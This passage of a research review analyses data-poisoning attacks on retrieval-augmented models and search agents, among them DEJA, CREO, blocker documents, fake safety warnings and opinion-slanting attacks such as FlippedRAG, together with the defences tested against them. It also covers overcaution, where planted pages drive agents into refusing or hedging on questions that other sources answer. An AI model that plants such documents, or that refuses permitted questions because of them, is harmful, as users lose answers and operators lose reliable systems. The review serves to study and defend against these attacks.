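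The comparison has a flaw that doesn't change the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues say they applied the same filter to every attack, but the blocker percentages fit a count out of all 100 questions, so the model may have refused some of those questions even before the attack. Even if every vague answer came from a question that passed the filter, the blocker attack's rate would be at most 57% on Natural Questions and 39% on HotpotQA.

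A stronger baseline is a planted document that orders the model not to give a definite answer. On Mistral-7B, this produced vague answers to 71% of the Natural Questions items and 73% of the HotpotQA items, about ten points below DEJA. On HotpotQA, the two Llama-2 models mostly refused to answer when given the order. Vague answers and refusals together made up 95% to 99% of HotpotQA replies with the order, compared with 87% to 97% with DEJA. DEJA's failures on HotpotQA were harder to notice, though no more frequent.

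The search seems to contribute less than its prominence in the design suggests. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-7B, the full attack made 80.8% of answers vague, while a version with a single draft of the final passage and no search made 73.1% vague. Removing the bridge instead lowered the rate to 70.5% and nearly doubled refusals, from 12.8% to 24.4%. The test had only 78 questions, so the drops in vague answers amount to six and eight answers.

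### Newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and both it and Mistral-7B are far behind current models. Zhang and colleagues also ran DEJA on three somewhat newer open models. The shares of vague answers were:

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | FiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 83.6% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.2% | 43.9% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 41.3% | 77.3% |

The two Qwen models resisted DEJA much better on factual questions, but the attack still succeeded on about half of them. Qwen3-4B is the smallest of the three models, so resistance doesn't simply increase with size.

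Unlike blockers, DEJA documents transfer well from one model to another. Documents made on Llama-2-7B produced vague answers from GPT-4.1 mini in 67% of cases, from Gemini 2.5 Flash in 71% and from Claude 3.5 Haiku in 47%. When the search ran directly on each of these commercial models, the rates were 76%, 94% and 58%.

These rates probably overstate the danger for factual questions. Zhang and colleagues don't say which question set produced them, but the figures for the Llama-2-7B documents correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 91. That is how many FiQA questions remained for Llama-2-7B with one of the retrievers, and no other set matches. If the transfer tests used FiQA, the rates come from the set on which every attack did best.

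No independent test of DEJA on models from 2026 seems to exist. The nearest evidence comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, who tested attacks that cause refusals on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They reran the blocker attack and the fake safety warning from *SafeRAG*, and added an attack of their own. It surrounds the subject of a harmless question with invented risks, such as a legal restriction, so that answering seems improper. The attacker develops the document on a separate model and never queries the target. The refusal rates were:

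| Attack | GPT-5.2: Natural Questions | GPT-5.2: HotpotQA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: Natural Questions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker document | 21.5% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 18.7% |
| Fake safety warning | 25.0% | 87.7% | 35.0% | 98.7% |
| Invented risk | 76.3% | 94.5% | 64.4% | 61.1% |

The blocker attack was much weaker on these models than on Llama-3-8B, where it caused refusals for 63.7% of the Natural Questions items. But a single planted document can still work on newer models. The fake warning worked well even on GPT-5.2 when the retriever found it, which happened for every HotpotQA question but only 36% of the Natural Questions items. Screening new documents for planted instructions completely stopped the fake warning on GPT-5.2. The same screening barely affected the invented-risk attack on Natural Questions, where GPT-5.2 still refused 73.1% of the time.

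Li and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it gave no direct or substantive answer. The reply about *The Great Outdoors*, which named three lakes, might not have counted as one. So although their results make it more plausible that DEJA would work on a 2026 model, they give no estimate of how often.

### More passages

An operator can try to dilute a planted document by retrieving more genuine passages, which helped somewhat against blockers in tests by Shafran and colleagues. Going from five passages to ten cut the attack's success rate from 66% to 51% on Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% on Vicuna-7B.

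Using more passages did not help against DEJA. On Natural Questions, when the number of passages went from four to ten, the share of vague answers stayed about the same for the Llama-2 models (96.7% to 98.9% for the smaller one, 93.5% to 94.6% for the larger) and rose from 85.6% to 92.2% for Mistral-7B.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models prioritize the planted document no matter how much other text surrounds it. But extra passages help only if they contain the answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that for most Natural Questions items, only one of the top five retrieved passages is correct, and that retrieving more adds mostly irrelevant text.

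They then added more correct passages to the corpus itself. With GPT-4o mini as the model, this reduced the success rate of three versions of the blocker attack from 59% to 87% of questions to between 1% and 5%. This was partly because the new passages pushed the planted texts out of the top five, so the result doesn't show how the model would weigh one planted document against several that agree on the answer. That test is the one most worth running for DEJA, because its documents rank very highly and would probably still be retrieved from a corpus with more correct passages.

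### Detection and three checks on meaning

DEJA's documents are ordinary prose, so perplexity barely separates them from genuine passages. On Natural Questions, a randomly chosen planted document had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. On FiQA the figure was 20%, because the planted documents read more smoothly than the genuine ones. A filter that removed high-perplexity text from the FiQA corpus would therefore remove mostly genuine passages.

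Rewording the user's question didn't help much either. On Natural Questions, it lowered the share of vague answers from 96.7% to 91.3%, whereas it had reduced the success rate of blockers to between 2% and 16%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three defences that examine what a text means. SelfRAG is a model trained to criticize its own retrieval and answers. Chain-of-Verification has the system check and revise its answer, and citation checking looks for support in the sources. The results, with vague answers first and refusals second, were:

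| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | FiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% / 0.0% | 82.0% / 4.2% | 95.2% / 0.0% |
| SelfRAG | 66.7% / 9.4% | 60.2% / 24.5% | 68.1% / 24.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 61.6% / 1.1% | 57.1% / 8.4% | 77.3% / 0.0% |
| Citation checking | 85.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 5.4% | 93.4% / 0.0% |

On HotpotQA and FiQA, SelfRAG mostly turned vague answers into refusals. It looks effective if only vague answers are counted, but the combined share of vague answers and refusals fell by less than three points. The change may still help an operator, who is more likely to notice refusals, but the user gets no answer either way. Chain-of-Verification did better, cutting the combined share by 18 to 28 points.

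Citation checking did almost nothing, probably because a reply that the records conflict does have a source in the planted document. These three methods mainly catch unsupported claims, so they are poorly suited to a claim whose support is fake. Defences built for conflicting evidence, which a later section covers, are a fairer test.

### Can the score be trusted?

GPT-4.1 mini both guided the search and judged the final results, so its scoring mistakes could inflate the success rate. If it sometimes gives 3.0 to a reply that people would find useful, the search will tend to select documents that produce such replies.

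In the first of two checks, Zhang and colleagues had four graduate students score 50 replies from each question set on the same scale, without knowing which documents came from an attack. The students classed 96.5% of the Natural Questions replies as vague, and the judge classed 94% as vague. The gaps on the other two sets were under two points, and the students' scores correlated well with the judge's (between 0.78 and 0.83).

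This is good evidence that the replies the judge labeled vague were vague, but weaker evidence that the judge can identify a useful answer. The judge had labeled at least 90% of the replies in each sample vague, so the samples can have contained only a few useful ones.

In the second check, four models judged replies from Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions:

| Judge | Vague | Refused |
|---|---|---|
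| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.8% | 4.7% |

The judge that guided the search gave the highest figure, as one would expect if the search had partly adapted to it. GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family, gave a figure ten points lower. Some of that gap comes from disagreement over whether a reply was vague or a refusal, and every judge found that at least 85% of the replies were one or the other. The main result therefore holds whichever judge is used, though the exact percentages could be off by about ten points.

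Neither check accounts for variation between runs. A question entered the test if the clean system's reply scored at least 4.0, but the same system might score lower on a second attempt with no attack. This may have happened on HotpotQA. When Zhang and colleagues left the question out of the planted document, 74.4% of answers were vague, although the document reached the top five passages only 71.0% of the time. The model read six passages, so the document may sometimes have come sixth, or some answers may have been vague for other reasons. A second clean run would have shown how often answers become vague without an attack, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. Such variation is unlikely to explain rates of 80% or more.

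### A dispute without evidence

DEJA uses the easier of the two methods from the first section, alleging a dispute instead of planting a rival answer. In Zhang and colleagues' sample document, an official-sounding body reports conflicting records about the film's setting. The printed parts name no rival location, so the model may have supplied Huntington Lake and Lake Arrowhead itself to fill in the alleged dispute.

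Unlike a careful reader, the models in these experiments usually didn't check what was in the other records or detect that none of the retrieved passages contained them. A model may accept a report of a dispute more easily than a false answer because the report doesn't openly contradict the genuine passages. For example, a passage that gives Bass Lake as the answer and one that reports varying accounts could both be true.

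The sample document also contains a sentence about how replies should treat the ambiguity, so it is partly an instruction, like the fake warning in *SafeRAG* but more politely worded. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the alleged dispute from the effect of being told to hedge. The difference matters to a defender because training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text would help against the instruction to hedge but not against the alleged dispute.

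### Does the attack exploit trained caution?

Developers train models to hedge or decline when evidence is uncertain or an answer could do harm. Zhang and colleagues argue that DEJA exploits this training, because a cautious model that reads about a dispute will avoid taking a side. If they are right, making models more cautious would also make them easier to attack.

Shafran and colleagues had found some support for this idea. Of the three models they could compare on DecodingTrust, a trustworthiness benchmark, Llama-2-7B ranked highest and was also the easiest to block. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and rankings on other safety benchmarks didn't consistently correlate with resistance to blockers.

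Li and colleagues provide better evidence. Documents they developed on Llama-3-8B made GPT-5.2, a different company's model, refuse 83.3% of Natural Questions items. Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse for similar reasons. A document that invokes one of those reasons should then work on many models.

That explanation fits an attack based on invented danger better than it fits DEJA, because a disputed film location isn't dangerous. A simpler explanation is that models tend to treat relevant-looking text as true, which is also why single-answer attacks work. A model that accepts a report of conflicting records will hedge even without being trained to be cautious. DEJA's results on newer models don't show which explanation is right, because Llama-3-8B and the two Qwen models have all had recent safety training but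 differ by about 30 points on Natural Questions. Running the attack on the same model before and after its safety training would test this directly, but none of these studies did so.

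## Search agents that stop answering

The systems in the last section searched once and answered from the passages they retrieved. A search agent can search again, open whole documents and compare them, which gives it more chances to discover that a planted page is false, but also more chances to encounter contradictions. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called CREO and found that one forged document per question could make some agents refuse to answer most questions.

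The agent has two tools. One searches a collection and lists five documents, and the other opens a document in full. When asked whether two plants both flower, it searches for the first plant, reads at least three documents, does the same for the second, and then answers. Questions like this one, which need facts from several places, are called multi-hop questions.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeSearch* that search agents usually search the open web, which their developers can't audit the way they could a private corpus. Of the 8,933 highly ranked search results they sampled, 4.3% came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites.

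### Forgeries in a closed environment

Wang and colleagues built a closed copy of the web with 197 million pages and published nothing on the real web. They placed a program between the agent and the search engine. Whenever the agent searches, the program adds the forged document to the results, sorts the results by closeness to the query and passes the top five to the agent. The forgery looks like any other page to the agent.

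The forged page has to compete with other pages to be retrieved, but the program helps it by adding the question to the front of its text when calculating its embedding. The agent never sees the added question. A real attacker would have to write the question into the page, so the test probably overstates how easily such a page would reach the agent.

The attacking model has the true answer and writes a short page that supports a different one. A DEJA document, by contrast, may contain just a claim that the answer is disputed.

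### How the attack and the warning develop

The attacker keeps a pool of up to ten strategies, which are plain-language descriptions of ways to mislead an agent. The pool develops in four steps:

1. In round 0, the attacker makes three attempts on each of 20 practice questions. A language model compares the attempts and writes down general strategies.
2. In rounds 1 to 3, the attacker tries each strategy on a few questions, and a language model revises it according to what worked.
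3. Each revised strategy gets a score, the share of 20 fixed questions on which it makes the agent either accept the forgery or refuse because of a contradiction.
4. A revision that resembles its parent replaces it only if it scores higher. A new kind of strategy fills a free place or replaces the weakest one.

Since the score treats deception and refusal as equally good, CREO is a single-answer attack and a confusion attack at the same time.

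The defender's model stays the same but receives a warning that describes the attacker's known strategies and tells it to be sceptical of documents that match them and to check those documents against others. Wang and colleagues ran each round twice, first with the previous round's warning (none in round 1) and then with a warning about the attacker's current strategies.

They tested five models on 100 questions from each of three multi-hop sets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. A language model judged what the forgery had done to each answer, which gives three measures:

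- **Untainted accuracy** is the share of questions that the agent answers correctly without relying on the forgery or refusing because of it.
- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share on which the agent uses the forgery as evidence, even if its final answer happens to be right.
- **Adversarial Paralysis Rate (APR)** is the share on which the agent refuses because the forgery contradicts other documents.

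The three rates don't always add up to 100%. The remainder includes ordinary mistakes and refusals that mention no contradiction, so the APR can understate how often an agent refuses.

### Deceived or paralysed

These are the results for HotpotQA in round 1:

| Model | Correct: no attack | Correct: attack | Correct: attack and warning | Adopted: attack | Adopted: attack and warning | Paralysed: attack | Paralysed: attack and warning |
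|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 90% | 28% | 36% | 48% | 30% | 23% | 30% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 20% | 22% | 20% | 12% | 59% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 11% | 11% | 24% | 7% | 65% | 82% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 45% | 50% | 8% | 1% | 29% | 38% |
| GLM-5.1 | 92% | 30% | 82% | 12% | 3% | 57% | 13% |

Without a warning, Qwen-Turbo most often accepted the forgeries, while DeepSeek-V3.2 most often refused to answer. DeepSeek gave the fewest correct answers of the five models, though it looks twice as robust as Qwen-Turbo if robustness is measured only by how often a model accepts the forgeries (24% against 48%).

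Wang and colleagues compared CREO with two older methods. FactSwap replaces the answer in a genuine document with another of the same type. AuthChain, a single-answer attack, writes one document designed to be both easy to find and persuasive. Averaged over the five models and three question sets, before the defender received an updated warning, the results were:

| Attack | Correct | Adopted | Paralysed |
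|---|---|---|---|
| FactSwap | 64% | 9% | 12% |
| AuthChain | 41% | 51% | 5% |
| CREO, round 1 | 20% | 27% | 48% |

AuthChain deceived the agents about twice as often as CREO. But the agents gave fewer correct answers under CREO because it caused so many more refusals. A test that counted only how often agents accepted false claims would have ranked CREO well behind AuthChain.

### What the warning did

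For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, the warning lowered adoption of false answers from 24% to 7% but raised paralysis by the same 17 points, from 65% to 82%. Accuracy stayed at 11%.

GLM-5.1 responded very differently to the warning. Its paralysis fell from 57% to 13%, and its accuracy rose from 30% to 82%, close to the 92% it reached without an attack. Its accuracy also rose from 9% to 57% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 16% to 49% on MuSiQue.

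With the warning, average adoption in the other four models fell from 29% to 21% across the three question sets. Paralysis rose from 45% to 48% and accuracy from 20% to 25%, so the warning turned some deception into refusals and some into correct answers. On MuSiQue, however, DeepSeek's adoption rose from 14% to 26% with the warning, while its paralysis fell from 70% to 59%.

Scepticism can therefore restore an answer or replace a false one with a refusal, depending on the model and apparently on the questions too.

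### The agents had an order to refuse

The agents' standing instructions, which Wang and colleagues print in an appendix, make the high paralysis rates less surprising. If the documents clearly contradict each other, the agent must point this out and refuse to answer. It must not judge which document is more credible or use its own knowledge.

An agent that noticed the contradiction and refused was following its instructions. The APR is therefore a combined measure of whether the agent detects a conflict and whether it obeys the instruction to refuse. The instruction alone doesn't produce refusals, because the agents had the same instruction under AuthChain and were paralysed on only 5% of questions. CREO's forgeries must have made the contradiction easier to notice or harder to dismiss. But Wang and colleagues report no test without the instruction, so their results can't show how often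 these agents would have worked out the right answer if they had been allowed to.

The order may also explain why GLM behaved differently from the other models. The warning is an instruction to be suspicious of certain documents, which is hard to follow without judging credibility. GLM may have prioritized the warning, and the others the order.

The ban on using memory also hurt accuracy. Without documents, Qwen3-Max answered 74% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and GLM-5.1 answered 70%. With the search tool and unannounced forgeries, they answered only 20% and 30% correctly. Even with the warning, Qwen3-Max did worse on these questions than it would have with search turned off. On MuSiQue, where the models knew far fewer answers, both still did better without documents than under attack.

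Memory may have helped GLM recover despite the ban, because a model that has memorized the answer can more easily identify the forged document. With the warning, GLM regained about 84% of its lost accuracy on HotpotQA but only half on MuSiQue. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed how they handled the conflict.

### From contradictory stories to a false consensus

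One of the study's examples shows how a single strategy changed. The original version called for several contradictory historical accounts, so that the agent couldn't establish what happened when, but agents defeated this by checking further. The revised version calls for sources that appear independent and all support the same wrong fact. Wang and colleagues describe this as an advance from interference to a "consensus illusion".

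For a confusion attacker, this changes the goal from a refusal to a single false answer. The search's score counts both, so it did not favor either.

The example isn't typical of the whole pool. Four of the ten final strategies date from round 0 and survived three rounds of competition. Three of those four rely on contradictory claims about a person's identity, the facts or the order of events. Another line of strategies developed from a false consensus with a planted debunking into a single authoritative-looking document with small inconsistencies.

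The strategy names can also be misleading. Several describe a set of documents, but the attacker forged only one per question, so the agent never saw multiple forged documents that agreed with each other.

The overall results don't show a move from confusion to deception either. In the first test of each round, average adoption fell from 27% in round 1 to 16% in rounds 2 and 3, when the defender had the previous round's warning. Paralysis stayed at 48% to 49%. The warnings gave lasting protection against false answers but little against refusals.

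Evolving the strategies added less than the study's framing suggests, and an attacker could apparently cause most of the loss in accuracy with the first strategies the model wrote. Qwen3-Max's accuracy on HotpotQA was 23% with the initial pool of strategies frozen and 20% after one round of evolution. The largest gap in the four settings tested was ten points, for Qwen-Turbo. Later strategies worked better when the agent had a fixed warning, with Qwen3-Max's accuracy falling from 25% in round 1 to 15% in round 3. Without a warning, accuracy was 20%, 18% and 18% against the strategies from rounds 1, 2 and 3.

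### Can the judge tell paralysis from deception?

Refusal and adoption are easy to confuse, because an agent that explains a contradiction has to mention the forged claim. The judge must therefore look at the agent's conclusion first, and can't count the result as adoption if the agent ends by refusing.

To check the judge, two people and two language models relabelled 100 of the agents' records, 25 from each of the judge's four categories. Each agreed with the judge on 96 or 97 records. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was at least 0.94.

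The four checkers disputed a total of seven records, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the judge had underestimated the attack in all seven. In one, the forged text included a claim that the relevant information was missing. The agent refused to answer, but the judge labelled the refusal as unrelated to the forgery. The judge may therefore miss refusals caused by casting doubt on the evidence, which is how DEJA works, but it seems reliable when two answers openly conflict. Because the check used equal numbers of records from each category, it tests rare labels fairly but doesn't measure the error rate for the actual mix of results.

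### Agents without that order

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested agents that were not instructed to refuse when sources conflict. Its 100 tasks require the agent to combine records, such as finding the supplier that had a valid safety certificate and also delivered three shipments on time. No genuine document states the answer. The attack adds one ordinary-looking document that names the wrong supplier.

Four of the five models solved 82% to 96% of the tasks without the false document and 1% to 26% with it. In the run that the researchers analysed most closely, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks without the document. When the document was added, it gave the planted answer on 68 of those tasks, stayed correct on 12 and failed in some other way on one, so at most one of the 69 failures was a refusal.

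This result is hard to compare directly with CREO because the truth was scattered over several records while the falsehood was stated plainly, which made the contradiction harder to see. GPT-5.4 also ran fewer searches, averaging 4.5 instead of 7.1. When the researchers added a document that stated the true answer directly, accuracy rose from 12% to 63%, but the model still adopted the planted answer on 29 of the 81 tasks.

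Better instructions also improved accuracy. A general reminder to verify the answer raised it from 12% to 28%, and telling the agent to trust underlying records over summaries raised it to 67%. The researchers don't regard the second instruction as a fair defence, because it practically describes the attack. But it gave the agent a way to settle the conflict, which the instructions in Wang and colleagues' study forbade.

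Agents also tend to believe misleading documents during longer research tasks. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that write reports after many rounds of searching. One misleading document raised the average share of reports endorsing its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Five models with search access had earlier classed all of these documents as misleading when asked to check them, so a model that misses a falsehood during research may still be able to recognise it when asked. The study measured only endorsement, so a report that declined to take a side would have counted as a successful defence.

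### Searching until the budget runs out

An agent can also fail by never finishing. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a program that wrote one document for each search and controlled how trustworthy, relevant and accurate the document was. Their experiment had no attacker, but they counted abstentions separately from runs in which the agent used up its 100 tool calls.

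At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini used up its calls on 32.0% of questions when the sources looked respectable and 62.7% when every source looked disreputable, even though the facts in the documents were still meant to be correct. At low effort, its abstention rate rose instead, from 14.0% to 22.5%. The user gets no answer in either case, but using up the calls uses far more of the operator's computing time.

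Less cautious agents gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Search-R1, an older open model trained to search, answered 19.5% of questions wrongly when given good documents and 79.2% when given irrelevant ones.

### When refusing is right

Rousseau and colleagues argue that an agent deserves some credit for abstaining when its evidence is poor. Their Reliability-Aware Score gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong or malformed one, and 1 − ρ if the agent abstains or exhausts its budget. ρ is the share of documents that are trustworthy, times the share that are relevant, times the share that are accurate. If all the documents are trustworthy and relevant but only half are accurate, ρ is 0.5 and abstaining earns half a point.

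That makes sense for an agent that has met bad evidence by accident. But every false page an attacker plants also raises the credit for refusing, so an attack that stopped the agent from answering would look partly like good behaviour. The score also ignores whether the agent could have found the answer anyway. In the half-accurate condition, the true documents agree with each other but the false ones may not, so an agent that compared them carefully could often work out which to believe.

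Other researchers base the decision to abstain on whether the evidence can support an answer. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), the system should refuse if the documents lack the information and report a conflict if they support more than one answer. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs the model not to abstain because of disagreement alone. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) expects the model to abstain when opinions conflict or the sources offer no single agreed answer, but to answer when one source is merely wrong or outdated. Only five of its 458 test items involve misinformation, and the paper describes the false claims as easy to spot.

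These rules would lead to different replies about the lighthouse at Tarnholt, for which two passages give 1887 and two others give different dates. The agent in Wang and colleagues' study would have to refuse to answer. An agent following *Knowing Before Answering* would report the conflict, and one following *From Evidence to Judgment* could answer 1887 and mention the other dates.

The instruction to refuse when sources conflict is the easiest of these rules to exploit. Anyone who can get the agent to read one contradicting page could stop it from giving an answer that every other source supports.

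Refusing can still be the better choice if a false answer would do much more harm than no answer, for example when someone asks about a drug dose and can call a pharmacist. By that standard, the warning improved DeepSeek's behaviour on HotpotQA, because it cut adopted forgeries by 17 points without reducing correct answers. GLM's results suggest the same warning can sometimes achieve more, at least when a model already knows many of the answers.

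## Contested questions: slant, balance and indecision

The forged pages in the last section contradicted known facts. Some questions, such as whether schools should require uniforms, have no agreed answer, and the best reply may set out both sides. An attacker can slant such a reply with documents that contain nothing false. Indecision caused by an attack is also harder to detect, because a fair reply may not take a side either.

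### Attacks that push one side

FlippedRAG, Topic-FlipRAG and DiscourseFlip are all meant to move answers towards a side the attacker has chosen, so they are closer to single-answer attacks than to confusion attacks.

In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) start with documents that already argue for the chosen side and add a short string of words to the front of each so that the retriever ranks it higher. To choose the words, they first get the system to copy out the passages it has retrieved, then use those passages to train an imitation of its hidden retriever. The model then reads more passages from the chosen side and summarizes what it reads.

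One experiment used 30 topics from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments on both sides of public controversies. The researchers altered three to ten documents per topic, and the model read three passages. Another language model rated the stance of each reply, with a complete reversal counting as a change of two points. An attack succeeded if the reply moved closer to the attacker's side, even if it only went from opposing the attacker's position to taking no side.

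In one setting, with Llama-3-8B, the attack moved replies towards "against" on 16 of the 30 topics. This is a success rate of 53%, but not all of these replies were necessarily reversed. The net shift was 21 points, whereas 16 complete reversals would have given 32. If no replies moved the other way, five were reversed and 11 moved by only one point, to or from neutral. Many of these 11 probably started at neutral, because Chen and colleagues report that replies on the chosen side became much more common.

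One of their comparison attacks resembles the alleged disputes in DEJA. It adds a fixed sentence to documents on the opposing side, claiming that experts dispute them. This moved replies towards "for" on 12 of the 30 topics (a net shift of 12 points) and towards "against" on 8 (a net shift of 5). Doubt about one side's documents can therefore help the other side, although the totals don't show how many replies became neutral.

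Topic-FlipRAG, published in 2025 by several of the same researchers, edits documents so that the retriever finds them for many related questions on a topic. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiscourseFlip*, extend this to questions that only touch on the topic. An attacker trying to spread the view that AI stocks are a bubble, for example, might target questions about Microsoft shares or the dot-com crash. An AI agent drafts each document, tests it on a stand-in model and revises it to cover more questions.

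Gong and colleagues planted ten documents on each of 40 topics and tested 5,843 questions. They scored each reply as 0 (against), 1 (neutral) or 2 (in favour). With Llama-3.1-8B and the retriever easiest to attack, DiscourseFlip moved 27% of replies towards "in favour" and 33% towards "against", compared with 9% and 13% for Topic-FlipRAG. With the most resistant retriever, DiscourseFlip moved 12% to 14% of replies.

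These rates include some changes that the attack didn't cause. With the most resistant retriever, Topic-FlipRAG's "for" documents reached Llama on only 0.7% of questions, yet 4.5% of replies moved towards "for". When Chen and colleagues asked an unpoisoned system the same questions twice, they recorded changes of opinion on 7% to 10% of topics, depending on the model. The DEJA experiments didn't include a second clean run.

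Both models that Gong and colleagues attacked were "abliterated", meaning modified to suppress refusals. The results therefore give little idea of how often an ordinary model would have declined to take a side.

### What readers came to believe

Chen and colleagues compared people who had read replies from a manipulated system with a control group. Both groups gave their opinions on a scale from 1 (against) to 7 (for):

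| Topic | Attacker's side | Control group | Manipulated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | For | 4.88 | 5.55 |
| Corporate income tax | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 |
| Medical aid in dying | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 |

All three differences were statistically significant. They averaged 1.2 points, or 20% of the scale, but medical aid in dying accounted for more than half of their sum. On every topic, opinions also varied slightly less in the manipulated group.

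Gong and colleagues had 81 students ask either a manipulated or a clean system about Joe Biden and LeBron James. About 52% of those using the manipulated system moved towards the attacker's side, and the average shift was 23% to 24% of the opinion scale. Opinions in the clean-system group stayed largely stable.

A third group of students used the manipulated system and looked for signs of manipulation. Only 22% correctly identified Biden as the target, and 7% identified James. Gong and colleagues conclude that the attack is well hidden, but on the Biden questions another 52% thought the system was manipulating them about something else, and only 26% considered the replies normal. No group looked for manipulation in clean replies, so the results don't show how much of this suspicion came from being asked to look for it.

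### Arguments for one side, the other or both

A confusion attacker would want the model to read arguments for both sides. Triedman and Shmatikov tested the effect of this in MILLSTONE, using arguments that people had written for ProCon. Their test included no attacker, and they put the arguments directly into the prompt without using retrieval.

The benchmark covers 107 issues. Before answering, a model receives no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mix, or equal numbers from each side. Triedman and Shmatikov used six neutral wordings of each question, three of which put the "against" position first, and ran each wording 15 times. They tested five models on all the issues and another four on ten issues where the first five had disagreed strongly. The nine models include Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Grok 3, which newer models have since replaced.

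Many answers depended heavily on which arguments the model read. On whether to take down historic statues, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split at first. It always supported removal when it read only arguments in favor, and opposed removal 97% of the time when it read only arguments against. When it read three arguments against and one in favor, it opposed removal only 59% of the time.

A single opposing argument can have a much larger effect. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. Adding one argument for the law reduced this to 6.7% of the time. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument moved their answers by more than 50 percentage points.

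The clearest result for balanced arguments is a drop in refusals. With no arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused to choose a side in 83% of its answers on gun control and more than 30% on each of 19 issues. With any arguments, even equal numbers from each side, the refusals almost disappeared. A confusion attacker would want the opposite. The model may have treated the prompt as a request to judge a debate rather than to give its political opinions.

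The prompts, however, required a choice between A and B, and some explicitly ruled out neutral replies. Like the yes/no health questions, they didn't allow a vague answer. Triedman and Shmatikov chart the average shifts in stance but don't break down the balanced results by issue.

Their main score also misses some of the indecision that the design could detect. Each model gets an "open-mindedness" score for each issue:

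score = 100 × Σ w · |p − p₀| · F / 9

Here p₀ is the share of "for" answers when the model is given no arguments, and p is the share with a given set of arguments. The weight w is 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for a three-to-one mix and 1 for one-sided arguments. F is 1 if the most common answer has changed and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose a model always answers "for" when given no arguments, but does so only 55% of the time when given balanced ones. Its answers are now close to a coin toss, but "for" is still the most common, so the change adds nothing to the score. A fall to 45% would add 18 points.

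The results without arguments show why a test should vary the wording as well as repeat the question. On each of six of the 12 issues where models disagreed most, Llama 3.1 8B chose "for" in 75 of its 90 answers (83.3%). The simplest explanation is that it chose "for" all 15 times with five of the wordings and "against" all 15 times with the sixth. If so, a test that repeated only one wording would have found no variation.

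### True documents and a rule for balancing them

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that adds only accurate documents, all arguing for the same side. A language model wrote the documents from material on ProCon. Two people checked 252 of the 588 and concluded that the sources supported every verifiable claim.

The test used 210 questions on 42 topics. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers, and GPT-5 mini scored each one +1 (for), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against). With two planted documents per topic (6.4% of the ProCon documents on an average topic), the mean score was +0.115 when they argued for and −0.129 when they argued against. With seven per topic (18.9%), the means were +0.373 and −0.325. Even then, on average, fewer than two of the five passages the model read were planted.

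The defence works between the retriever and the language model. A small classifier labels each retrieved passage as for, against or neutral. The system then gives the model two passages for, two against and one neutral, instead of the five highest-ranked passages. It also instructs the model to weigh the best evidence on each side evenly and to reflect the disagreement if the question is genuinely contested.

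Yang and colleagues compared four settings to separate the effects of the rule and the instruction. These are the mean scores with the two largest amounts of planted text:

| Planted text | No defence | Instruction only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| For, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
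| Against, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the defence's effect came from balancing the passages. The instruction alone had little effect when the planted text argued the case against, probably because an instruction can't supply the missing arguments. The full defence also brought the mean scores of four other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, to between −0.034 and +0.063.

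Choosing passages that differ in content was less effective than choosing them by side. Differently worded passages can still all argue for the same side. When the planted text argued against, choosing for varied content let through slightly fewer planted passages than the balancing rule, but the mean score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for balancing alone.

The rule depends on the classifier, which sometimes mislabels the side a document supports. In one case, planted documents supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled two of them "against", so the rule put them in places reserved for the other side, and the model read four planted passages instead of three.

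### What an average of zero hides

A mean score near zero can describe very different sets of answers. Suppose a system answers one contested question ten times:

| Ten answers | Mean | Variance | Neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five for, five against | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Three for, three against, four neutral | 0 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Ten neutral | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Ten for | +1 | 0 | 0% |

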